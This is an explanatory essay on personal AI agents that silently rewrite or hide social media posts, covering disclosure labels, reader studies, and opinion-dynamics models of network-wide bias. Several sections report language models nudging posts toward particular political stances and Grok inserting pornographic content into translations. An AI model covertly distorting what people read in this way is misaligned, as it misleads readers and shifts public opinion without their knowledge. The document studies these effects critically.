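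The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including harm to civic debate. Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that it too falls short of dealing with AI edits that push posts toward one side. Sandra Wachter, one of the researchers, calls this a form of influence "the law has yet to catch up with" (University of Oxford, *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation*). They studied AI that platforms offer to their users. An agent that a reader installs independently is even further from the Act's reach, because its developer may not run a platform.

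## Whether readers can keep track of what was changed

The law seems to give readers no right to a visible notice when their own agent rewrites a post, so their chances of following its edits depend on how the provider designs it. There are four things a reader may not know:

- *That a filter is on.* The reader set it up months ago and forgot, or someone else set it up.
- *That it changed this item.* The reader remembers the filter but takes this particular post for the author's own.
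- *What it changed.* A mark shows that the agent edited the post, but not which words are new.
- *Why.* The reader can see the edit but not the rule or instruction behind it.

The table compares an agent that removes the clinic post without any mark with one that rewrites it without any mark.

| What the reader may not know | Silent removal | Silent rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| That a filter is on | The feed is shorter, which the reader may notice if the filter removes a lot | The feed has its usual length |
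| That it changed this item | Nothing on the screen raises the question, though a neighbor may mention the post | The post is there and seems complete |
| What it changed | The whole post is missing, and the reader can find it on the resident's own page with the filter off | Any word may be new, and only a comparison with the original shows which |
| Why | The post matched a rule, or the classifier made a mistake | The same reasons apply, and the model may also have made changes that no rule asked for |

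The silent rewrite has one advantage over silent removal, because the reader still knows that the resident posted something and, if suspicious, can open the original and compare. After a silent removal, the reader doesn't know there is a post to look up.

*Recoverability* is how easily a reader can find out that the agent changed something and see the original. A tool can make the original easy to see and still leave the reader unaware that anything changed. Vigil marks each rewrite with a visual indicator and restores the original with one click, which is about as good as current tools get. Kang and colleagues rely on the user to catch the model's mistakes, because every intervention requires the user to act. But in Vigil's automatic mode, the user acts only once, in the settings, and after that the indicator is the only cue to restore the original.

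### A joke extension at *The New York Times*

In March 2018 a *New York Times* fact-check of President Trump's claims about trade misquoted an earlier *Times* article by Jim Tankersley. Tankersley had written that America's trade deficit narrowed dramatically during "the Great Recession", but the fact-check replaced that phrase with "the Time of Shedding and Cold Rocks".

Gizmodo's *New York Times Issues Correction After Editor Fails to Turn Off* attributes the mistake to a browser extension called "Millennials to Snake People", which a senior editor, Justin Bank, had left running. The extension replaces "millennials" with "Snake People" and makes similar substitutions for other phrases common in articles about that generation. The mistake appeared online but not in the printed paper. In its correction, reproduced in Language Log's *The Time of Shedding and Cold Rocks* (2018), the Times advised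 readers to disable the extension "when copying and pasting". A Language Log commenter who had read the article had looked up the substituted phrase, thinking it was an obscure reference.

Bank had chosen to use the extension but overlooked one of its edits, a joke he would surely have recognized if he had stopped to look at it. He copied the altered sentence, and it reached people who had never installed the extension, presented as a quotation from a named reporter. Belshaw's *Browser extensions FTW* quotes Bank's follow-up article, in which he admits his embarrassment but still recommends such extensions.

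Gizmodo (2016) reported an earlier accident of this kind, in which an extension changed "Donald Trump" to "Someone With Tiny Hands" in a *Wired* story during editing. *Wired* later corrected the story.

Both substitutions were easy to catch because they were absurd. If an agent had changed "the Great Recession" to "the recent slowdown", the commenter would have had nothing to look up, and Tankersley might never have noticed. A filter that hides articles could have led Bank to omit something important, but it could not have produced a false quotation.

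### How often people notice

The closest test of a silent rewrite suggests that people are bad at noticing even large changes. In *Outer Limits*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) built an extension that replaces the content of a Reddit page without changing its address or surroundings. They asked people to open two posts from the humor community r/funny. Some people saw the real posts, while others saw a different title, text, image and comments, also from r/funny. The researchers warned some people in each group that the posts might have been altered.

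Afterwards, participants rated how much they agreed with statements about the content, such as that it seemed altered. The 219 people in the final sample gave similar ratings whichever version they had seen, and the warning made no significant difference. The researchers could rule out average differences of half a standard deviation or more, but they chose that limit after collecting the data.

The replacements may have looked better than they were because the owner of one of the real posts had deleted it. That page showed "[deleted by user]" and "[removed]" in place of the title and text, so the real version may have looked odd too. The replacements were also whole Reddit posts, not AI rewrites. Even so, the result makes sense, because someone who sees only one version of a page has little to go on, and a warning doesn't supply the original.

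Smaller AI edits are also hard to spot, according to *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 214 people each saw four posts. One was entirely human-written, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 or the small model Gemma 3 4B had altered the other three with the kinds of edits writers ask for. When asked whether a human had written each post without AI, participants were right 49.1% of the time and answered "don't know" 13.2% of the time. They recognized 67.3% of the human posts but only 43.0% of the altered ones, so they tended to assume a human author when in doubt.

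The lightest request, "Refine this post", produced the edits that people recognized least often (38.7%). Edits by agents told to change as little as possible may therefore be the hardest to see. Readers rated posts as more trustworthy when the model had been told to insert a new idea than when it had only refined them, although no human had checked the idea.

People who have installed an agent know it may be editing what they read, so they may be more alert than these participants were. But recognizing AI style wouldn't tell them much, because many authors now polish their own posts with AI. A reader who thinks the clinic post sounds artificial can't tell whether the agent or the resident is responsible.

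### The badge and its critics

If readers can't rely on noticing edits, the agent has to mark them. DIY-MOD puts a small "Modified by DIY-MOD" badge in the corner of each post it edits. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh report that the participants who browsed Reddit with it all considered these badges essential. One said that the badges "built trust" even when an edit failed, because they showed that the post was related to the filters. These are the opinions of 15 people after an hour, and the study didn't compare DIY-MOD with a version without the badge.

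Some of the people interviewed before the tool existed had the opposite worry, that a visible edit draws attention to what it hides. The woman with the jewelry phobia called this the "knowing it's there" problem. A badge on a friend's photograph would remind her that the friend is wearing jewelry.

DIY-MOD's scoring adds to the conflict by favoring edits that look seamless, even though the software then attaches a badge to show that something was changed. These aims are compatible in a photograph, where the reader can see from the badge that the picture was edited but can't tell what was changed. Someone recovering from an eating disorder may want exactly that. The combination works less well for text, because a reader who knows only that something in the clinic post was changed has reason to doubt every sentence in it, including the date of the vote.

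DIY-MOD also adds the badge when all its attempts to edit a picture fail and the picture is left unchanged. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh chose this deliberately because they preferred an unnecessary badge to an unannounced trigger, and participants used the badge as a cue to look away. This is sensible protection, but a reader who believes the badge will mistake a real photograph for an altered one. A separate label for these cases, such as "Matches your food filter, not changed", would give the same protection without the false statement.

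No single solution to the "knowing it's there" problem suits everyone, so an agent could let readers choose, for each filter, between a badge on each post and an entry in a list they can open later. The woman with the phobia might choose the list for jewelry, because she is unlikely to quote or act on a retouched necklace, and keep the badge for political posts.

### Whether readers read labels

A label helps only if people see it. In *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) tracked people's eyes as they read news articles that ChatGPT had edited or partly written. Everyone first read four articles without a label. Then half saw a one-line label above each article, and the other half saw a full paragraph about what the AI had done and how journalists had checked it. Both kinds of label came from the publisher's side rather than from a reader's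 own agent.

The researchers had told participants to read the notice before the article, but six of the 40 said afterwards that they had not noticed or read it in at least one session. People scrolling at home, with no instructions and no eye tracker, would probably miss such notices more often.

Among the other 34, the one-line notice made people look longer and move their eyes around more, especially when the AI had only edited the article. The paragraph-long notice had no such effect, although it contained far more text. Prajod and colleagues suggest that a short label leaves readers with a question, so they search the article for the answer. In interviews, participants strongly preferred either a detailed notice or a short one that they could expand. But participants always read the unlabeled articles first, so practice or fatigue may explain part of the difference between reading with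 and without a notice.

The one-line notice on edited articles was also vague. It disclosed that an AI tool had added "an extra layer to the editing process", but not what the tool had changed. A label such as "One insult removed" would be shorter and more specific. The experiment didn't include a label like that, but its results suggest that a label should name the change.

General warnings seem to achieve little. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 669 writers had to acknowledge a pop-up warning that AI may distort their text, once before they edited the AI's version and again before they chose which version they preferred. They still endorsed the AI's text as reflecting their views. Readers have even less chance of acting on such a warning because, unlike the writers, they don't know what the text was meant to say. *Know Your Author*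 (2026), an experiment with AI labels on short stories, suggests that a label's effect may depend on whether readers notice and remember it. A notice in the settings that rewrites may contain errors is easy to forget by the time a reader encounters an error.

### Other ways to show an edit

Designers have several alternatives to the badge, and an agent can combine them.

| Remedy | What the reader learns | What it costs |
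|---|---|---|
| Badge on the item | That the agent changed this item | Clutter, and a reminder of what the edit hides |
| Original on hover | What the original said | The reader must suspect something first, may uncover a trigger by accident, and has no pointer on a phone |
| Marked-up differences | Exactly which words changed | The marks can expose the words that the reader wanted to avoid |
| Log of changes | What the agent has done over days or weeks | The agent must store the originals, and few people may open the log |
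| Dimming before hiding | Which items the filter would remove | The unwanted items stay on the screen during the trial |
| Copying the original | Nothing while reading, but quotations stay correct | The pasted text may contain what the filter removed |

Showing the original on hover, as Heremik's clickbait filter does, suits headlines, which are short and rarely traumatic. For the clinic post, a writer's word processor would cross out the old sentence and underline the new one, but then the reader would see the insult after all. An agent can mark only its own words instead, here with square brackets:

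> Council votes Tuesday on closing the Elm Street clinic. [I think closing it would be a serious mistake.] Come at 6.

The reader now knows which sentence the resident didn't write and can rely on the date and time. An ordinary program can place the brackets by comparing the two texts, so they don't depend on a language model's account of its own edit. If the agent rewords the whole post, the brackets become useless because they enclose everything, which is a practical reason to prefer an agent that replaces only one sentence. When the agent deletes words without replacing them, it needs to leave a visible gap instead.

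Dimming content instead of removing it lets people check what a filter catches. *Weedout for YouTube* (Mandrysz, 2026) describes a Safari extension that removes videos carrying YouTube's "Made with AI" badge. Its dim mode fades those videos instead, "so you can verify before you trust it". An agent that rewrites content could offer a similar check by showing each proposed rewrite beneath the original for a trial week. This would do no harm to someone who is merely tired of rude posts, but it would expose someone with a phobia to the content they want to avoid.

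The *Times* would have avoided its mistake if copying the altered text had produced the original. Browsers let an extension decide what a copy command puts on the clipboard, so an agent could supply the author's words whenever a reader copies from an altered post. The reader might then paste an insult into an email without having seen it, so the agent should also show a short notice, such as "Copied the original, which differs from what you see". Readers would still spread the altered version when they share screenshots or retell a post from memory.

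Researchers could compare some of these designs without building a new agent. *Social-Annotate* (2026) describes a research extension that can rewrite posts on a live site. In its "aware" mode, participants can switch between the original and altered content, and in its "blind" mode they can't. An experiment could use the two modes to measure how often people switch to the original and whether seeing it corrects their view of the post's author.

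### Markers, explanations and a history

*Pilot* (Goyal, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the most thorough attempt to show readers what a filter is doing, a Bluesky tool that ranks and hides posts but doesn't rewrite them. Ten people compared three versions in sessions of about 75 minutes. All three versions let people choose sources and rate posts by how much they wanted to see more like them. The second added filters and an editable list of the reader's rules. The third also marked where it had hidden posts, explained why each visible post had appeared, showed how much each rule affected the feed, and kept a history so readers could return to an earlier state.

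| Participants who agreed, out of ten | Simplest version | Middle version | Fullest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| They trusted the tool to interpret their requests correctly | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| The controls got in the way when they just wanted to read | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Trust was lowest when people could see their rules but not what the rules did. The fullest version showed both, but half the group found that its controls interfered with reading. The study had only ten participants, so differences of two or three people mean little. Everyone also used the simplest version first, and the fullest version added many features at once, so the study can't show the effect of the markers alone.

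In the interviews, six participants rejected numerical detail on individual posts, and five said they would open an explanation only if something looked wrong. Participants much preferred totals. After seeing what proportion of the available posts the filter was hiding, one said, "this is showing me what my feed actually is." A daily line such as "34 posts hidden, 12 reworded" would probably suit most readers better than a reason under every post.

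The way participants found mistakes is worrying for anyone who wants to extend this approach to rewriting. Six of them discovered a problem by reading the feed, and in every case the tool had applied a real preference too strongly. One person had marked a handful of food posts as interesting and then saw little else. Readers can notice when a feed is full of food, but a rewrite that reversed a neighbor's opinion would look like any other post. If people open explanations only when something looks wrong, they won't open the explanation for that rewrite.

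A tool that rewrites posts would also be less able to explain its changes accurately. For every post it considers, Pilot records which rules matched, how they affected the score and whether the post appeared. It produces its markers and explanations from this record, so they can't contradict what the ranking did, although some rules depend on topic tags that a language model supplies. A model that rewrites a post keeps no comparable record of its reasons. Comparing the two texts shows what changed but not why, and if someone asks the model why it changed a sentence, it generates an answer that may be wrong or incomplete.

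Pilot requires a closer match between a topic and a rule before it hides a post than before it promotes one. Goyal and colleagues explain that readers can see and correct a post that shouldn't be there, but they don't notice when a post is wrongly hidden. The same reasoning supports an even stricter standard for rewriting, because readers see the altered text but have no reason to suspect a mistake and correct it.

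Readers can also lose track of the rules. Goyal and colleagues use the term "preference debt" for the work that builds up as old rules stop matching what a person wants. One participant expected to visit the list every couple of days to fix the effects of hasty ratings, and another wanted the tool to check in occasionally. For an agent that rewrites, a monthly question such as "You asked for calmer posts in June. Keep doing this?" would also remind the reader that the filter is on. DIY-MOD's filters that expire after a day or a week achieve something similar without a prompt.

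### How long it takes to find an error

Even if an agent marks every rewrite and keeps every original, the reader still has to compare some of them to learn whether the rewrites are accurate.

Say the agent rewrites 20 posts a day and distorts 2% of them. The reader checks one rewrite a day at random and always recognizes a distortion when the original is next to it. Each check then has a 2% chance of finding an error, so the average wait is

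1 / 0.02 = 50 days

By then the reader has read 50 × 20 = 1,000 rewrites, of which about 20 were distorted. The reader has found one of those and has probably mistaken the rest for the original text. Some readers will wait much longer than average to find an error. The chance that 50 daily checks find nothing is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, and it takes 149 days of checking to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

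In general, if the agent makes n rewrites a day and distorts a fraction e of them, a reader who checks one a day waits 1/e days on average and meets ne distorted rewrites a day. The number of distorted rewrites read by the time the first one comes to light is therefore

ne × (1/e) = n

Lowering the error rate doesn't reduce the number of distorted posts the reader sees during the wait. If a better model distorts only 1% of posts, the reader waits 100 days instead of 50 but has still read about 20 distorted posts by the end. The better model spreads the harm over twice as long, but it also gives the reader twice as long to become confident that the agent makes no mistakes.

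Checking more rewrites finds errors proportionally faster, but few people will compare five pairs of posts every evening. It helps more to check the rewrites most likely to be wrong. Suppose a second model flags two of the 20 rewrites each day as doubtful and catches 80% of the distorted ones. The agent distorts 0.4 posts a day on average, so 0.32 of the two flagged posts, or 16%, are distorted. A reader who checks one flagged rewrite a day finds an error after about six days, having read two or three distorted posts. These rates are invented, but Kaliutau's results suggest that a model with a good checklist can catch many changes of meaning. The other 20% of distorted rewrites would not be flagged, so the reader should still check an unflagged one now and then.

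## What happens when many people read through such agents

A reader can check how accurate one agent is by comparing its rewrites with the originals. But readers also discuss what they read, and if many of them use agents, a reply or a joke may refer to words that others in the conversation never saw.

### Two versions of one post

Suppose Ana reads the clinic post as the resident wrote it, while Ben's agent replaces the insult with "I think closing it would be a serious mistake." A supporter of the closure replies, "Heartless idiot here. Shall I bring biscuits on Tuesday?" Ana can tell that the supporter is answering an insult with good humor, but Ben sees a stranger insulting himself for no reason. Ben's agent might also soften the reply, perhaps to "I support the closure. Shall I bring biscuits on Tuesday?" The exchange would then make sense to Ben, but he would miss the joke and wouldn't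 know how graciously the supporter had taken the insult.

Quotation causes more trouble. If Ana tells Ben that the resident called people heartless idiots, Ben has reason to think she made it up, because he has read his agent's rewrite and believes it is the original post. If his agent had hidden the post instead, he would ask "What post?" and Ana could show it to him.

Hiding posts and rewriting them can leave readers with equally little text in common. Suppose Ana and Ben follow the same feed of 100 posts, and each has an agent that independently acts on 30 of them. Whether the agents hide or rewrite those posts, Ana and Ben will on average share 0.7 × 0.7 × 100 = 49 posts word for word. If the agents hide posts, each of the other 51 will be missing for at least one reader, who can say they haven't read it, whereas if the agents rewrite posts, both readers will think they have read all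 100.

Linguists use the term *common ground* for what people in a conversation can take for granted between them. Some of it "is necessary for meaningful communication", according to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda. People build it partly by picking up each other's words, so that "the blue thing with the handle" becomes "the jug" and everyone knows which object that is.

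Experiments with machine translation show that altered text can make it harder for people to settle on shared terms. Yamashita and Ishida had eight pairs of people from China, Korea and Japan work together on tasks that required them to refer to things. In one condition the pairs used English, and in the other they used their own languages through a chat program that translated their messages. With translation, they had trouble agreeing on what to call things. The program didn't translate the same term consistently, and when one person repeated the other's word, it could come back as a different word.

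*Difficulties in establishing common ground in multiparty groups using machine translation* (2009), a study of groups of three with three native languages, suggests that listeners in a group need to follow the exchanges between the speaker and the other listeners. People who read through private agents can't do this, because nobody sees anyone else's version. Translation has improved greatly since these studies, but even with better software, readers who asked for different edits would still see different versions.

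X is now a much larger example, though the platform runs the feature rather than the reader's own agent. In April 2026, X began automatically translating posts with Grok for users worldwide, who can turn the feature off (PiunikaWeb, 2026). This led to a conversation that hiding posts could not have produced, when a Japanese manga artist's story about American soldiers in a barbecue restaurant reached about 24 million views. Unseen Japan thinks it would probably have stayed a small Japanese conversation under the old system.

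The same article reports that the surname "Takaichi" sometimes appears as "Takai", and that X doesn't mark translations that are guesses. *Twitter’s “AI” translate feature is deep into hardcore pornography* (Holwerda, 2026) describes far worse cases, in which Grok added pornographic descriptions to harmless posts. An author who saw only the original post would not know what the replies were about.

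Feeds already show people posts that assume a background they don't share. *Finding Common Ground* (2026), a study of Bluesky's "starter packs" (lists of accounts to follow), notes that engagement-based ranking predicts whether someone will interact with a post, but not whether they share its assumptions. The study measures common ground by the words accounts share, and deliberately doesn't count paraphrases. On that view, an agent that turns a community's slang into plain English may help a newcomer follow the conversation, but it also removes the vocabulary they would need to join it.

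An agent could prevent some of these misunderstandings with an ordinary text search. When a reply quotes words that are in the original post but not in the version on screen, the agent can add a note such as "This reply quotes wording that your filter changed." The search would miss replies that allude to the original without quoting it.

### How a shared bias spreads

Ana and Ben will probably discover that their versions of a post differ when they argue about it. If everyone's agent tilts posts in the same direction, readers may not notice, because they have no differences to argue about.

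Tsirtsis and colleagues, who measured how language models change the stance of posts, also built a mathematical model of what such changes could do to a whole social network. It extends a well-known model by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen from 1990. Opinions are numbers from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor), and a person's "neighbors" are all the people whose opinions influence that person. Each round works like this:

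1. Everyone expresses an opinion x.
2. An AI changes it to f(x), which is what other people perceive.
3. Each person averages the perceived opinions of their neighbors, giving more weight to the more influential ones.
4. The person's new opinion is a mixture of that average and the opinion they started with. The starting opinion has weight λ, which measures stubbornness, and the neighbors' average has weight 1 − λ.

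As a formula, where Wᵢⱼ is the share of person i's attention that goes to person j,

xᵢ(t + 1) = λxᵢ(0) + (1 − λ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t))

In the simplest version, the AI pulls every opinion part of the way toward a fixed point ν:

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

If m is 1, the AI changes nothing, and the smaller m is, the harder it pulls. With m = 0.8 and ν = 0.7, an opinion of 0.5 looks like 0.54 and an opinion of 0.9 looks like 0.86. Putting this f into the first formula splits each new opinion into three parts:

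new opinion = λ × (starting opinion) + (1 − λ)m × (neighbors' true average) + (1 − λ)(1 − m) × ν

If λ is 0.3, the three weights are 0.30, 0.56 and 0.14. The term with weight 0.14 has the same effect on the person as one more neighbor who has 14% of the influence and always holds the opinion ν. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore call the AI an "invisible neighbor". Unlike the visible neighbors, it influences everyone and its opinion stays fixed.

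Now suppose that everyone is equally stubborn and equally influential, and that the average starting opinion is 0.5. The *one-off bias* is how far the AI moves the average opinion when it edits everyone once:

(1 − m)(ν − 0.5) = 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

After one round the average opinion is 0.528, a smaller move than 0.04 because people hold on to part of their starting opinion. But in the second round they express these shifted opinions and the AI shifts them again, which brings the average to 0.544. It then goes to 0.552 and eventually settles at about 0.564. The lasting shift is

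(1 − λ) / (1 − m(1 − λ)) × one-off bias = 0.7 / 0.44 × 0.04 ≈ 0.064

This is about 1.6 times the one-off bias, because neighbors pass on influence but add no opinion beyond the ones they started with. The final average therefore depends only on the starting opinions and the AI, with weights of 0.30 and 0.14. The AI supplies 14% of each new opinion but determines 0.14 / 0.44, or about 32%, of the final average.

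A network amplifies the bias only when m(1 − λ) is greater than λ, which happens when people are fairly open to influence and the AI's edits are fairly light. If λ is 0.5, the lasting shift is only 0.033, which is less than the one-off bias.

### What the simulation assumed

Real edits aren't linear, so Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations with a curve fitted to Gemma 3 12B's edits, on a network of about 81,000 Twitter users with 1.8 million follower connections. A fixed fraction of users passed everything they expressed through the AI, and the rest never used it. Starting opinions clustered around 0.25 and 0.75, and each simulation ran for 100 rounds.

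In one set of runs, 40% of users started out in favor of abortion. The average opinion stayed on the "against" side without the AI, but became more favorable as the share of AI users rose. The researchers then fixed that share at 60% and tried different levels of stubbornness and different starting splits. In the most extreme case, the long-run shift was 8.9 times the one-off bias. Results were similar on Facebook and Google Plus networks.

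The 8.9 is the maximum over many settings, and it is a ratio, so it can be large partly because the one-off bias is small. In the straight-line version, a ratio that high requires people to give their starting opinions a weight of about 0.1 or less. The simulation also did not include news, friendships that end or readers who distrust what they see. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study on a real platform to measure the effect.

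Adoption can change as well. In 2026, LinkedIn discontinued its tool for improving posts after more than two years. In a variant of the simulation, people became less likely to use the AI as their opinions grew stronger. When this effect was larger, the average opinion moved even further in the AI's direction, possibly because the AI also tones down the writing of people who already lean in its direction, so they are more persuasive without it.

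All of this concerns people whose own posts go through an AI, whereas a reader's agent edits the posts they read. If everybody uses the same AI, the equations are the same in both cases. If only some people do, the two cases affect different people. Suppose half the population, scattered evenly through the network, reads through an agent with m = 0.8 and ν = 0.7. By the same equations, the users' average opinion settles at about 0.549 and the non-users' at about 0.526. Non-users therefore shift about half as far as users, just from listening to them. This is an inference from the model that the researchers did not report.

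### Hiding and rewriting in the same model

The model can also represent a filter that hides posts, but Tsirtsis and colleagues didn't use it that way, so this comparison is also an inference. Hiding posts changes the weights W, which set how much each neighbor's opinion counts. A neighbor whose posts never appear has no influence, and the others have more. Rewriting posts leaves the weights alone and changes f, which determines how the neighbors' opinions look to the reader.

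Suppose a reader has two equally influential neighbors, one at 0.2 and the other at 0.8, so the true average is 0.5. If the agent hides the first neighbor, the reader perceives an average of 0.8. If the agent rewrites both with the f above, they appear at 0.30 and 0.78, and the perceived average is 0.54. For this reader, hiding shifts the average more than seven times as far as rewriting does.

The comparison looks different for a whole town. In this example, half the residents start at 0.2 and half at 0.8, and everyone listens equally to both groups, with λ = 0.3. The table shows where opinions settle if every resident uses the same kind of filter.

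| Filter | Group that starts at 0.2 | Group that starts at 0.8 | Town average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Hides everyone in the other group | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Hides half the posts of the group that starts at 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Rewrites every post toward 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Rewrites every post toward the reader's starting opinion | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

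When each resident's filter hides everyone they disagree with, the distortions cancel out and the town's average stays at 0.50, but the groups never move closer together. With a shared rewriter, the gap between the groups narrows to 0.18, the same as with no filter, but everyone moves toward the view its rewrites favor. In a referendum on the clinic, the rewriter could change the result. The hiding filters would not, though they might make it harder for either side to accept.

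The third row shows that hiding posts can also move everybody. A rule against insults might remove half of one group's posts simply because that group is angrier, and with these numbers the average then shifts slightly more than it does with the rewriter. So a whole town moves when its filters share a slant, whether they hide posts or rewrite them.

Unlike hiding, rewriting can shift opinion even in a town where everyone agrees. If all the residents start at 0.5, the rewriter still moves them to 0.564. People are also more likely to write their own rules for hiding ("no football", "no insults"), whereas a rewriter's leanings come from a model that millions of others may be using. Rewriting is therefore more likely to give many people the same slant, though a popular default rule for hiding would carry the same risk.

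### Agents from different providers

In the model, competition between providers can prevent a shared slant if their agents lean in opposite directions. If half the readers use an agent with ν = 0.7 and half use one with ν = 0.3, the slants cancel and the average stays at 0.5, with the two groups about 0.06 apart. But if the second agent has ν = 0.65, the average still shifts by 0.056, almost as much as with a single provider.

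Current models are closer to the second case. Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* that models from different companies tended to push posts in similar directions, for example toward gun control and away from the death penalty. All nine models pushed posts against the death penalty. When they turned arguments for it into posts, 11% to 23% of the posts came out against it, while at most about 2% of posts based on arguments against it came out in favor.

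The researchers suspect that the models learned from much the same internet text. They also cite Buyl and colleagues, who found that models reflect the prevailing ideology of their developers' region. A reader wanting an independent second opinion might therefore do better with a model from another region than with another company's model from the same region, though nobody in these studies tested that on rewrites.

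Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, use a related model to compare one AI for everyone with several specialized ones. Each person in the model is trying to learn a fact, starts with one imperfect clue and then repeatedly averages their belief with their contacts' beliefs. An AI collects these beliefs, gives people a weighted average of them and keeps retraining on the resulting beliefs. Ideally, everyone would end up at the plain average of the original clues.

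When the AI retrains too quickly, it largely relearns beliefs it helped create, so no range of weights reliably brings people closer to that ideal across different kinds of network. Giving more weight to a minority whose views the AI would otherwise underrepresent isn't a reliable fix either, because it can help when the two groups are moderately separated but do harm when they are highly separated.

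Several "local" AIs do better than a single global one. Each learns from people who know about one topic or place, so a mistake about one subject doesn't spread to the others. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that in their model local AIs improve learning even when they retrain quickly, and that replacing them with a global one leaves people worse informed about at least one subject.

Five general-purpose assistants from five companies aren't local in this sense, since each tries to cover everything. An agent that relied on the town's own newspaper and council minutes for the clinic debate would be closer to local. The result concerns AIs that summarize what people believe, and a reader's filter does something narrower. A private rewrite doesn't become training data by itself, but the replies people write after reading it can, so some of the same feedback is possible.

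### Agents that share the reader's opinions

An agent might also learn its reader's politics and tilt posts to match. Such an agent would be easy to build. When Tsirtsis and colleagues made the political viewpoint in Gemma's instructions more liberal, its edits became more favorable to Hillary Clinton and less favorable to Donald Trump. A provider wouldn't have to write such instructions if the agent picked up the reader's leanings from a stored profile.

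In the model, this means setting ν to each reader's own starting opinion, as in the last row of the table. This has the same effect as making people more stubborn, because the agent repeats the reader's starting opinion and so adds 0.14 to its existing weight of 0.30. The remaining gap between the two groups is 0.26, compared with 0.18 without a filter and 0.60 when people hide the other side altogether.

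So a personalized rewriter would divide the town less than strict hiding, at least with edits this light. But its users would misjudge their opponents. A reader who starts at 0.2 would see a neighbor at 0.8 as someone at 0.68, and might go to Tuesday's meeting expecting a compromise that nobody there is considering. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, who suggest making political posts easier for the other side to engage with, ask "How much transformation is too much?" The danger here is that readers could like the result and keep making the edits stronger. The model keeps the strength fixed, so it can't show how far they would go.

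### Authors who write for the filter

When authors notice that agents stand between them and their readers, some will change how they write. Something similar is already happening with AI search. *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) advises businesses to add machine-readable markup for prices, reviews and specifications, so that AI systems can extract them easily. It also finds that AI search strongly favors reviews, publishers and other third-party sources, while Google's mix is more even and includes social media. *Agentic AI Optimisation (AAIO)* (2025) expects content providers to have a growing incentive to adapt to AI agents, and calls the result a "virtuous cycle".

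This advice is for companies that want software to find and recommend them and is not evidence about personal filters. But the same incentive applies to personal filters. If assistants rank newspaper reports above neighbors' posts, the resident might get more people to Tuesday's meeting by persuading the local paper to cover it than by posting about it herself.

The two kinds of filter encourage different habits in writers. If many readers' agents hide insults, the resident can reach those readers by leaving out "heartless idiot", which would be good for nearly everyone. But she could instead write that the closure's backers "have clearly never needed a doctor", which is nearly as contemptuous and might get past the filter.

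If readers' agents rewrite insults instead, she has less reason to hold back, because those readers won't see the insults. She will also get misleading feedback. A neighbor who saw only the polite version may send a friendly reply, which may lead her to conclude that people don't mind being called idiots.

A rewriter that weakens opinions also encourages exaggeration. With the f used above, a resident whose opinion is 0.2 appears to readers at 0.30. To appear at 0.2, she would have to write as though her opinion were 0.075, and neighbors without an agent would then think she is more extreme than she is. Someone whose opinion is 0.1 can't appear at 0.1 whatever she writes, because even a post at 0 appears at 0.14. Authors would need to know how the agents behave to make such corrections. They could easily test drafts on a single dominant agent, so a variety of agents would at least make the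 corrections harder.

A more cooperative arrangement would let authors supply alternative versions themselves. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that websites publish a second layer of content for AI agents beside the one for people. Both layers would come from the same store of content, and the version for agents would carry a record of its origins. The proposal is meant to give agents text they can process efficiently, but authors could use the same structure to offer, say, a plain version of a post without the insult. The agent could then follow the reader's rule by showing a version that the resident wrote herself, instead of rewriting her post.

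Few people will write everything twice, and those who insult others on purpose have no reason to. Writing two versions also lets someone tell agents one thing and people another. The resident might give agents a neutral notice of the meeting, so that supporters of the closure turn up too, and keep the call to oppose the closure for readers who see the original. An agent would therefore need to compare the two versions before trusting the one meant for it.
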